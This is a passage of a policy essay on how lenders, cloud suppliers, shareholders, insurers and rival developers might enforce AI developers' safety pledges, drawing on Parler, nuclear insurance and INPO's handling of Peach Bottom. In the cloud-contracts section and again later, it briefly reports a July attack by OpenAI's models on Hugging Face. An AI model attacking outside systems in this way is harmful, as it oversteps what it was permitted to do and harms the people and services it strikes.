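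A lender would have more reason to apply this penalty than to stop lending, because it would earn more from a developer that broke its word. Each lender could also act under its own contract, without an agreement with its competitors. A $400 million charge would matter less to Anthropic than losing its computers, but it is about as much as Anthropic would lose if 180 of its large customers, each spending the average for that group, left for a year.

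Banks that finance data centres also have some influence. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or premises, or can be ended early. Nearly all of that spending falls after September 2027, so lenders still have time to ask for safety terms. No published loan to a developer or its suppliers is known to include such terms.

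### What cloud contracts allow

Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon or Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. A cloud company that cut Anthropic off without a contractual reason could therefore release Anthropic from tens of billions of dollars in minimum payments. To punish a broken safety pledge without risking those payments, the supplier would need a contract clause that allowed it to cut Anthropic off for breaking the pledge.

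Outsiders can't check whether such a clause exists. Rijo's list of the 33 documents attached to Anthropic's S-1 includes a chip lease and several financing agreements, all heavily redacted, but no cloud service contract. Most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are also undisclosed. No public contract between a frontier developer and a supplier is known to mention safety pledges.

Ordinary cloud contracts govern how customers use the computers. Amazon's standard terms, for example, let it suspend a customer whose activity threatens other people's security or exposes Amazon to liability. Such terms would cover the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face more readily than a skipped evaluation or a late report. But OpenAI has negotiated its own contracts, and no supplier is known to have suspended it over the attack.

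Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, shows how fast a cloud company can cut off a customer. In January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon announced that it would suspend Parler's account the following night. It had already sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores at about the same time, and Parler went offline.

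Parler sued, arguing that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice and had conspired with Twitter, a competitor. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found that the contract allowed Amazon to suspend a customer immediately for breaking its terms, and that Parler had offered very little evidence of a conspiracy. Parler was back online with another host about a month later.

Three large suppliers cut off Parler within days of each other, with no known agreement between them, because they had all seen the same events and could read the posts. They also had little to lose, since Parler was a small customer. Suppliers would have more to lose by cutting off Anthropic or OpenAI, which are among their largest customers, and would find it harder to confirm a broken safety pledge, because much of the evidence is inside the developer.

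### Making suppliers enforce the rules

A law could specify in advance when a cloud company must act. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that computing suppliers help governments regulate AI by securing the models on their computers, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers were doing, and acting against customers that broke the rules.

The proposal relies partly on information that suppliers mostly have already. A cloud company can often tell, without reading a customer's data, whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing it has used. This information would help catch a developer that kept training after promising to stop. It would have helped much less in the disputes of February 2026, which were about whether Google had run certain tests and what OpenAI's framework meant.

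Heim and colleagues drew on a 2023 US executive order that had started to create reporting duties for cloud companies, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later work has looked at the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report how much computing a training run used and where it took place, but leaves open how to build such a system securely.

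A legal duty would remove several of the obstacles to private action. A regulator would decide whether there had been a breach, so SpaceX would not be judging its own rival. Amazon could not put the value of its shares first, and suppliers that stopped service together would be obeying the law rather than running a group boycott. To cover Google and xAI, the duty would have to apply to computers that a developer owns as well as to cloud companies' outside customers.

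### What selling shares to the public changes

In its first public share sale, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, with trading due to start on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June, but Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that investors now expect the offering next year.

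Investors have the most leverage before they hand over their money. About $79 billion from the November sale went to Anthropic and the rest to earlier shareholders. If a buyer now sells those shares in protest, Anthropic keeps the cash. A lower share price would still do Anthropic some harm, because it would make future fundraising more expensive and staff shares less valuable.

A public company has to tell investors about important risks, so its filings can give a coalition shared knowledge of a breach, which critics lacked in February. Anthropic warned in its amended S-1 on 2 November that it might "imminently" reach the level of AI-driven progress that its Responsible Scaling Policy treats as a threshold. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers that had violated its usage policy, which outsiders could hardly have worked out.

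Filings also have to attract buyers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic played down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors learned less about the company's promises from the filing than they could have.

People who buy shares in a US offering can sue over an important false claim in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue the banks that sold the shares, unless the banks investigated properly. The 22 banks that Anthropic used therefore had some reason to check its claims about safety.

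Courts are less willing to find that a company's general promises about its conduct misled investors. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued after the company's chief executive resigned in 2010 for violating the ethics code it had publicly promoted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against them in 2017 because such a code describes aspirations. A developer could make the same argument about a roadmap that it calls "not hard commitments". The argument would be weaker for a specific statement, such as a claim to have completed a particular test.

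The same court was tougher on Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2021. Google had found a flaw that exposed users' private data and didn't disclose it, while Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The court let the main claims proceed, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. A developer could face a similar claim if it warns investors that it might cross a safety threshold when it already has. But shareholders sue over losses on their shares, so they have little to recover if a developer breaks a pledge and its share price doesn't fall.

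Ordinary shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders on general matters, because a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of those votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's business partners hold mostly non-voting shares, so Amazon's $238.7 billion gives it very little say in a shareholder vote.

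The trust was meant to balance profit against Anthropic's public mission, and it could in principle choose directors who hold the company to its pledges. Mowshowitz doubts it would be a strong check. He writes that the founders can overrule it if employees side with them, and that its members look more like those of a corporate governance body than a safety one. Founders also control Meta and Alphabet through shares with extra votes.

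In November 2023 investors used their influence over OpenAI, a frontier developer, to restore its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to staff who wanted to follow, other investors pressed for his return, and he was back within a week. The board had not accused him of breaking a particular safety pledge, but the investors clearly wanted the business to continue without disruption.

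AI shares fell in autumn 2026, but it is hard to attribute the fall to safety news. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) lists the Hugging Face attack and warnings from AI executives alongside political defeats, doubts about profits and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. By mid-November, Anthropic's expected valuation was about $600 billion lower than investors had hoped a few months earlier. But the company's growth had slowed in the third quarter, which would have been reason enough to lower it.

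Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, at a price above the expected range of $70 to $78. The investment chief of Brooks Macdonald, a British wealth manager, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", and cited doubts about competition and the size of the market. Investors had read about the attack in July and the executives' warnings in September, and they still wanted more shares than Anthropic had first offered. Some may have asked for a lower price because of safety concerns, but nobody has measured how many.

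OpenAI still has to go through this process. PitchBook reported in June that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the two banks that led Anthropic's sale, were also leading OpenAI's. Either bank could ask OpenAI to state in its prospectus who decides when a model has reached "Critical" and what happens then, because the bank may be liable if the statement is false. A bank that also insisted on stricter safeguards would risk losing its fee to a less demanding competitor.

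## Could insurers refuse cover or make it conditional?

An insurer that covers a developer's legal liability has promised to pay if the developer's model harms somebody, so it has a reason most customers lack to care about broken safety pledges. In the earlier example, skipping a safety test added one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion accident, and a hospital's share of the expected harm was only $10,000. An insurer that had agreed to pay the first $2 billion of damages would expect to lose an extra $20 million. Like Greif's merchants, it would have its own reason to act. Whatever other insurers did, it would want to raise its price by at least that much or insist on the test.

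Insurers have promised frontier developers very little of this kind, though, and in 2026 many of them were trying to cover less AI risk.

### How an insurer disciplines a client

Insurers can charge a risky client a higher premium, or make it pay the first part of any loss. They can inspect the client, or cover it only if it takes certain precautions. They can exclude certain harms from the policy, or refuse to cover the client at all. After an accident, they can refuse to pay if the client broke the terms of the policy or lied to get it.

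In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but had used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

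An insurer could punish a broken safety pledge in the same way if it made the developer's published framework a term of the policy. A developer that skipped a promised evaluation would risk losing its cover. The policy would have to specify which version of the framework applied, because developers can rewrite their frameworks at any time. Each insurer could set this term alone, and several might be able to agree on it under their narrow antitrust exemption. No frontier developer has published an insurance policy that contains such a term.

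Insurance can also make clients less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A developer that pays for its own accidents has a financial reason to prevent them, and that reason weakens once an insurer pays instead. Insurers inspect clients and set conditions partly to counter this, so an insurer that sells cover without doing either may leave the public worse off than if it had sold none.

### When insurance makes clients safer

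In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes two steps for working out which effect is stronger. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that would gain from the conclusions but didn't pay for the research.

Insurance reduces harm only if it meets two conditions. First, there must be distortions, meaning anything that makes companies less careful than they should be even without insurance. If there are none, insurance can only add moral hazard. Second, insurers' efforts to prevent losses must outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates.

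The standard example of a distortion is a judgment-proof company, one that could owe more than it can pay. A company with $1 billion loses all of it whether it causes $2 billion or $200 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger accident. Trout once treated this as the main problem in AI, but changed position. Commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that themselves.

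In 2025 Trout thought such a bill might still bankrupt Anthropic or OpenAI. This is out of date for Anthropic, which by Mowshowitz's count had $131 billion on hand even before its share sale. A large enough catastrophe could still bankrupt any of them.

Trout found other, stronger distortions. Developers are racing for market share, and work on preventing a rare catastrophe wins them few customers. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can copy the results. One developer's disaster could also turn the public against all developers, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 turned it against the American nuclear industry, so a careless developer suffers only part of the resulting harm. Finally, founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Customers do notice everyday faults such as made-up answers, so developers already have a commercial reason to fix those. Trout therefore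 expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes and very little with ordinary product failures.

Whether insurers would make the effort depends on the size of the policy, the type of insurer and the law. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers that specialise in one industry tend to prevent more losses, as do mutual insurers, which the next section discusses. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't negligent, leaves lawyers less room to argue, so preventing accidents becomes a better investment than contesting claims.

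The studies that Trout cites fit this pattern fairly well. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to make companies more careless, while insurance against major accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to make them safer. In another study, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. But these drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so the study is weak evidence of how monitoring would affect a developer that doesn't want an inspector.

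Nuclear power is the closest comparison. A 1957 law required American plant operators to carry insurance, and insurers formed a pool to provide it, now called American Nuclear Insurers. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those that do badly. Its ratings roughly match the government regulator's reports, so they probably reflect real differences between plants. However, the pool was already insuring operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout concedes that it is hard to say how many such accidents would have happened without the pool.

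Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier developers considerably more careful about catastrophes, but that it won't do so unless governments intervene.

### The case against, from cyber insurance

Legal scholars have been more sceptical. Trout summarises two of their articles. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point out that an insurer can pay to make a client safer, then lose that client to a competitor that can charge less because the client is now a better risk and the competitor did not pay for the improvement. Abraham and Schwarcz accept, however, that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses.

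Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw lessons for AI from the record of cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They found that cyber insurers struggle to judge how well a client protects itself, so they set premiums mostly by things they can easily check, such as the client's size and industry. They also found that insurers sometimes hire lawyers who bury damaging information, which reduces the client's legal liability but makes harm more likely.

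This second finding is a particular problem for enforcing safety pledges. An insurer's inspector might be the first outsider to learn that a developer had skipped a test. But the insurer would lose money if that news led to lawsuits, so it would have a reason to keep quiet, and customers, suppliers and researchers would learn nothing from the inspection.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their risks well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers' losses that year were only 32.4% of premiums. But profits are poor evidence of discipline, because an insurer can make money from careless clients if it charges them all enough and excludes the worst disasters. Trout accepts that the figures reveal little about how well insurers priced individual clients.

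Cyber insurers have also made cover conditional on precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which they could do without pricing each client exactly. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, gives them more credit for this than Schwarcz and Wolff do, arguing that their requirements largely determined what companies did about security. But it adds that in roughly 20 years the market never developed a reliable way to verify what clients said. Insurers that relied on an AI developer's own account of its testing would have the same problem.

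### Insurers retreat from AI

Many insurers are trying to exclude AI risks from their ordinary business policies. In April 2026, The Information reported that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Approved exclusions are optional, but CSIS expects many insurers to use them when policies next come up for renewal. It calls this "regulating by withdrawal" because insurers are refusing the risk instead of setting conditions for covering it.

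Insurers have understandable reasons to refuse or limit cover. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, assessed generative AI against nine criteria that insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk. Generative AI failed three outright, because the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and clients know far more than insurers about how they use the technology. Thousands of companies may also depend on the same model, so a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

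A few specialist insurers are instead offering cover for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley asks applicants how they govern their use of AI. CSIS found that these products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client.

Frontier developers have larger policies, but these are still small compared with the claims they face. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), relaying a Financial Times report, put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, though this figure was disputed. Even $300 million is only about two days of OpenAI's revenue at this autumn's pace. The same report said that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion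 copyright settlement with authors, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

Anthropic warned in its October share prospectus that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for larger losses (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to the filing, even the whole insurance industry might lack the money or expertise to cover the harm. This warning is plausible, even though companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those categories include many of the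 disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

### Why a general exclusion punishes no breach

An exclusion for all AI harm applies equally to developers that keep their pledges and those that break them. In the earlier example, the insurer expected to lose an extra $20 million if the developer skipped its test. A policy limit of $300 million would reduce that expected loss to $3 million, and an exclusion would reduce it to zero, so the insurer would have no reason to find out whether the developer had run the test.

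Exclusions in ordinary business policies mostly affect companies that use AI, not those that develop it. A hospital that can't insure itself against AI mistakes may buy less AI from every developer. Careful developers would lose sales along with careless ones, as they would in Gary Marcus's boycott of the whole industry.

Insurers could do more to enforce pledges if they covered a hospital's use of one developer's model but not another's. The hospital would then have a selfish reason to switch, which it otherwise lacks. Munich Re's evaluation of the mortgage tool suggests that insurers can assess individual products. But an insurer would treat developers differently in this way only if the customers of those that broke pledges made more claims. A hospital would hardly be more likely to face a lawsuit because a developer had skipped testing whether its model could help someone make biological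 weapons.

The largest developers can also manage without outside insurance. Anthropic's $131 billion was more than six times the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide. A large company can also set up a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, as Microsoft and Google's parent company already have. A captive provides formal cover and access to reinsurance (insurance for insurers), but is unlikely to discipline the company that owns it.

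Developers would still feel some pressure. Trout writes that business customers practically require them to hold general liability and cyber policies, so a developer that no insurer would cover might lose sales. But many customers would probably accept a captive's policy, or a direct promise from a company with this much cash. Anthropic already makes such promises. Sellers reports that its prospectus disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are commitments to cover somebody else's losses without limit. A refusal would hurt smaller developers more because they have less cash.

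Directors may care about insurance more than the company does. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when people sue a company's leaders personally, and Sellers notes that Anthropic expects it to cost more. As a condition of cover, an insurer could require the board to check that the company is following its safety framework. But Trout cites a 2006 study by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, which found that these insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate misconduct.

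### What compulsory cover would change

Refusing insurance is a much stronger sanction when the client can't operate without it. CSIS gives the example of Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports admit only tankers that have insurance against spills, collisions and injuries. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used financial sanctions to deny this insurance to tankers carrying Iranian crude. Without it, the tankers could no longer unload, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply.

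Trout proposes a law that would create a similar requirement for AI. It would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes, including attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological or chemical weapons. Each developer would need cover of perhaps $2 billion or more from an insurer with a high credit rating, and captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure) wouldn't count.

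Trout contrasts this with a law requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for many kinds of AI harm. Under such a law, insurers could sell policies cheaply and wait to see what claims came in, while the largest developers used their own captive insurers. An insurer with billions at stake on a handful of clients would have to study the danger in advance.

A higher premium alone would be a weak punishment, even under the stricter law. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A 50% surcharge after a broken pledge would add at most $100 million, or little more than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Losing the cover would matter far more, because the developer would have to stop.

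That might be too severe for a government to allow. Trout expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million voluntarily, and doesn't want AI development to halt because nobody will sell a policy. Governments could therefore press developers to set up a mutual insurer, and threaten to make commercial insurers form a pool if the developers didn't. Either the mutual or the pool would probably be the only insurer in the market, so a developer couldn't escape its conditions by going to a competitor. That would solve the problem Abraham and Schwarcz identified. But without firm government backing, an insurer created to guarantee cover could hardly refuse it to a company worth $1.5 trillion. It would be more likely to impose conditions and surcharges.

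A single insurer might also resist better safety standards. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If one developer adopted a stronger safeguard, the others might look negligent for not having it, and the insurer would have to pay for their accidents. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which removes this reason to keep standards low. Even then, the insurer would enforce pledges that reduced its expected losses, such as a promise to test for dangerous capabilities, but would have little interest in a promise to publish a report on time.

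### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also use catastrophe bonds to raise money from investors to cover disasters. Investors pay into a fund and earn a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Google's parent company used these bonds in 2020 to insure against earthquakes. For an AI catastrophe, a law could require the fund to go to victims, so that they would get some money even if the developer went bankrupt.

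The interest rate on these bonds could become a public measure of how dangerous investors thought a developer was. Suppose a developer issued $10 billion of them and then broke a pledge. If investors raised their estimate of the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 3%, they would want at least $100 million more in interest each year on another $10 billion of bonds. Each investor would be protecting its own money, so they wouldn't need to agree on a boycott. Unlike the findings of a private inspection, the change in price would be visible to everyone.

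This would work only if each developer issued its own bonds. A bond covering the whole industry would raise costs for careful and careless developers alike, just as a general exclusion does. Bondholders also have no inspectors, so they would learn of a breach only after someone else found it.

Defining the disaster would also be difficult. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to help poor countries in a pandemic. The conditions for payment were so demanding that COVID-19 did not meet them until April 2020, a month after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. An AI disaster might be even harder to define, because people could disagree for months about whether a model had caused it.

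### Can anyone price the risk?

Compulsory insurance and catastrophe bonds both require someone to price disasters that have never happened. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could do this for individual AI developers. Trout agrees that it would be hard, but argues that insurers have coped with rare disasters when they knew what to look for. For example, a 1981 study calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in every 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

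This example is weaker than it looks. The 1981 study appeared after the Three Mile Island accident, which the insurers may have known about but the 1975 report could not have included. Insurers charge high premiums when they are unsure, which can look like foresight if the risk turns out to be high. The insurers in this example had also capped their payouts.

Insurers did much worse with dangers they hadn't considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and got through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered business interruption had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. An AI catastrophe could easily be another danger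 that insurers haven't planned for.

CSIS suggests that the federal government collect data on AI incidents and prepare to cover catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. The data would help insurers price common accidents but would be less useful for unprecedented ones. A government guarantee would make insurers more willing to sell cover, but Trout warns that a badly designed one would create severe moral hazard, because developers could expect taxpayers to pay for their mistakes.

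Trout falls back on the argument that crude prices are better than none. An insurer could charge larger developers more, which might at least discourage reckless expansion. But two developers of equal size would pay the same even if only one had kept its pledges. To punish the one that broke them, the insurer would need to make keeping the pledges a condition of cover. It could do that without a precise estimate of the danger, because an inspector can check whether a developer ran a promised test without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

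## Could rival developers police one another?

An insurer that wants to check whether a developer ran a promised test needs inspectors who understand such tests, and many people with that knowledge work for the developer's rivals. Rival developers resemble the Maghribi merchants more than any other group does. They are few, they know the trade, and a scandal at one can hurt them all. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill made this last point about oil companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission as writing that an industry's reputation and perhaps its survival "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members".

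Maghribi traders worked as one another's agents, so each could refuse to do business with a cheat. Frontier developers have less to withhold from one another because they mostly compete. Google rents computers to Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't depend on anything OpenAI sells.

Their motives are a bigger problem. If Anthropic accused OpenAI of skipping a test and OpenAI had to delay a model, Anthropic would gain customers whether or not the accusation was fair. A developer that expects to skip a test itself might prefer to stay silent about a rival's lapse.

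A developer might also respond to a rival's breach by breaking the same pledge. Anthropic's policy had allowed for this since its second version, in the footnote about competitors without equivalent safeguards. This punishes the rival, in a sense, by taking away the lead it gained by cheating. The threat of it could deter cheating if every developer would rather everyone kept the pledge than everyone broke it. But if the threat fails, two developers will have broken the pledge instead of one, which increases the risk to the public.

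### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear operators have dealt with some of these problems. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own safety standards, and that December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Deepwater Horizon commission's report, describes how INPO worked about thirty years later and presents it as a possible model for oil companies.

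INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. Nobody could inspect their own employer. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. INPO matched the industry's salaries, which government inspectorates often can't. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

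It then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO announced only the sites that had earned a 1. It kept the other grades from the public, but met the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

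The grades also affected what operators paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators, covers damage to their plants. NEIL could see INPO's grades and charged less to insure sites with good ones. No operator had ever left INPO, but one that did would have had to show NEIL how it would get equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would quickly have discussed cancelling the operator's cover.

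The Price-Anderson Act also requires nuclear operators to help pay for one another's accidents. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), each site carries $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, so an accident like that would not trigger these payments.

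This arrangement was similar in many ways to that of the Maghribi merchants. Nuclear operators had a private interest in one another's conduct, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told them all at once who was falling short.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known use of peer pressure was against Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

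INPO's inspectors reported declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's two most senior executives. They returned after a year, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a team to check on progress. He found the management defensive. After another early inspection in October 1986, INPO raised the grade to 4.

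On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. It had learned this from General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to Philadelphia Electric's managers, without result.

By then INPO had been warning the company for more than two years. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after it got one. INPO had also raised the grade less than five months before the regulator closed the plant. Its inspectors had noticed poor supervision and bad attitudes, but Pate's letter suggests they hadn't known how bad things were in the control room.

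INPO learned more after the shutdown. At Philadelphia Electric's request, it formed a panel of five industry people to advise on the recovery. In December 1987 the utility refused to let INPO see the records of the company's internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an "inherent right to know the relevant facts", and the company gave way. An INPO manager then went through about seven inches of interview records. Witnesses described video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and one time when everyone there was asleep.

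In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but blamed headquarters for it. He pointed out that shift supervisors and the plant manager had lost their posts, while nobody at head office seemed to have been held responsible. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the insurer, to the other companies that owned part of Peach Bottom, and to the head of the NRC, the regulator. Critics of AI developers have never managed to give insurers, business partners and regulators the same account at the same time.

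Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, less than a month after the letter, according to TMIA (2019), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety in Pennsylvania. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO with helping to force out the company's leadership. That year the NRC also fined the company and some of its employees. The NRC (1988) confirmed in a letter to a state official that the company's fine was the largest a utility had received.

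### What INPO could not have done alone

The operators put the most pressure on Philadelphia Electric nine months after the NRC had closed its Peach Bottom plant. By then the company was earning nothing from the plant and needed the NRC's permission to restart it. Pate had earlier sent many of the same complaints to the same executives without much effect.

INPO still added something, because Pate told the company's board directly that he worried its recovery plan might satisfy the NRC without changing anything at headquarters. But the NRC was making a similar complaint, so it is hard to say how much difference INPO made.

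Much of INPO's ordinary influence also depends on the government. The NRC requires every site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up after an accident, and only NEIL sells it. An operator that left INPO could lose this insurance and so break the NRC's rules. Congress also requires operators to share the cost of one another's accidents. Without the regulator and the law, INPO would have only its inspections, its grades and the embarrassment a chief executive feels when explaining a grade of 4 to 25 others.

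In some industries, embarrassment may be enough to make companies comply. After the 1984 poison gas leak in Bhopal, India, chemical companies set up a safety programme called Responsible Care. The American trade association can expel companies that don't comply, but *Changing Business as Usual* cites research suggesting that pressure from other executives has mattered more than the threat of expulsion.

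The same chapter describes two cases in which the government reduced its oversight and self-policing failed. American electric utilities persuaded regulators to rely on their voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The commission ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed".

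Nuclear operators also had the advantage of not competing for customers, since most American electric utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies. If Peach Bottom had closed, a utility in Ohio wouldn't have won its customers, so the Ohio utility had little reason to exaggerate the plant's problems or keep a useful safety procedure to itself. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell to the same customers, many of whom already pay both.

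### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

A law could give AI developers a financial interest in one another's safety, as the Price-Anderson Act did for nuclear operators. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others should have to pay the rest. Friedman took the idea from the guaranty funds that American states run for insurance, in which the surviving insurers cover the customers of one that fails.

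Riskier developers would owe larger shares. Friedman suggests estimating each developer's risk with a formula that uses factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Suppose developer A causes $300 billion of damage and can pay only $200 billion. Three others, B, C and D, have risk scores of 5, 3 and 2. They divide the remaining $100 billion in that proportion, so B owes $50 billion, C $30 billion and D $20 billion. If C had lowered its score from 3 to 1 before the disaster, it would have owed only $12.5 billion, and B and D would have owed more.

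This would change how rivals react to a broken pledge. Suppose A skips a promised test, and this adds one percentage point to the chance of the disaster. B's expected bill would rise by $500 million, C's by $300 million and D's by $200 million. Unlike the hospital in the earlier example, B would have enough at stake to act. It could spend $50 million investigating A and expect to save far more than that if the investigation made A run the test.

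Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on common practices and outside audits, or insuring one another. He would let them choose how to respond because he thinks they know more than regulators and can move faster. He answers the worry about moral hazard by pointing out that the others would pay only after A had run out of money. He prefers this rule but would allow exceptions for a developer that the public needs to keep in business. Such a developer might have to repay the others over time.

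The rule would exclude many disasters because the largest developers have become so rich. Friedman mentions Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage. Anthropic had about that much on hand even before its share sale, so it could probably pay for a disaster that size alone. Its rivals would then owe nothing and have no more reason to watch it than they do now.

Like insurance priced by size, a formula based on size would also fail to account for broken pledges. To account for them, it would have to include an inspector's findings, and the law would have to give the inspector access. B has no right to see A's test results, even though it may have $500 million at stake.

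A would face no consequences for breaking its pledge unless a disaster followed or its rivals found a way to pressure it. After a disaster, the rivals would have a reason to help A in court, because they would pay less if the victims couldn't prove that A was at fault. Cyber insurers who hired lawyers to bury damaging findings had much the same incentive. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law, because developers have little reason to fear sharing damages if courts rarely award any.

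### A mutual insurer for AI developers

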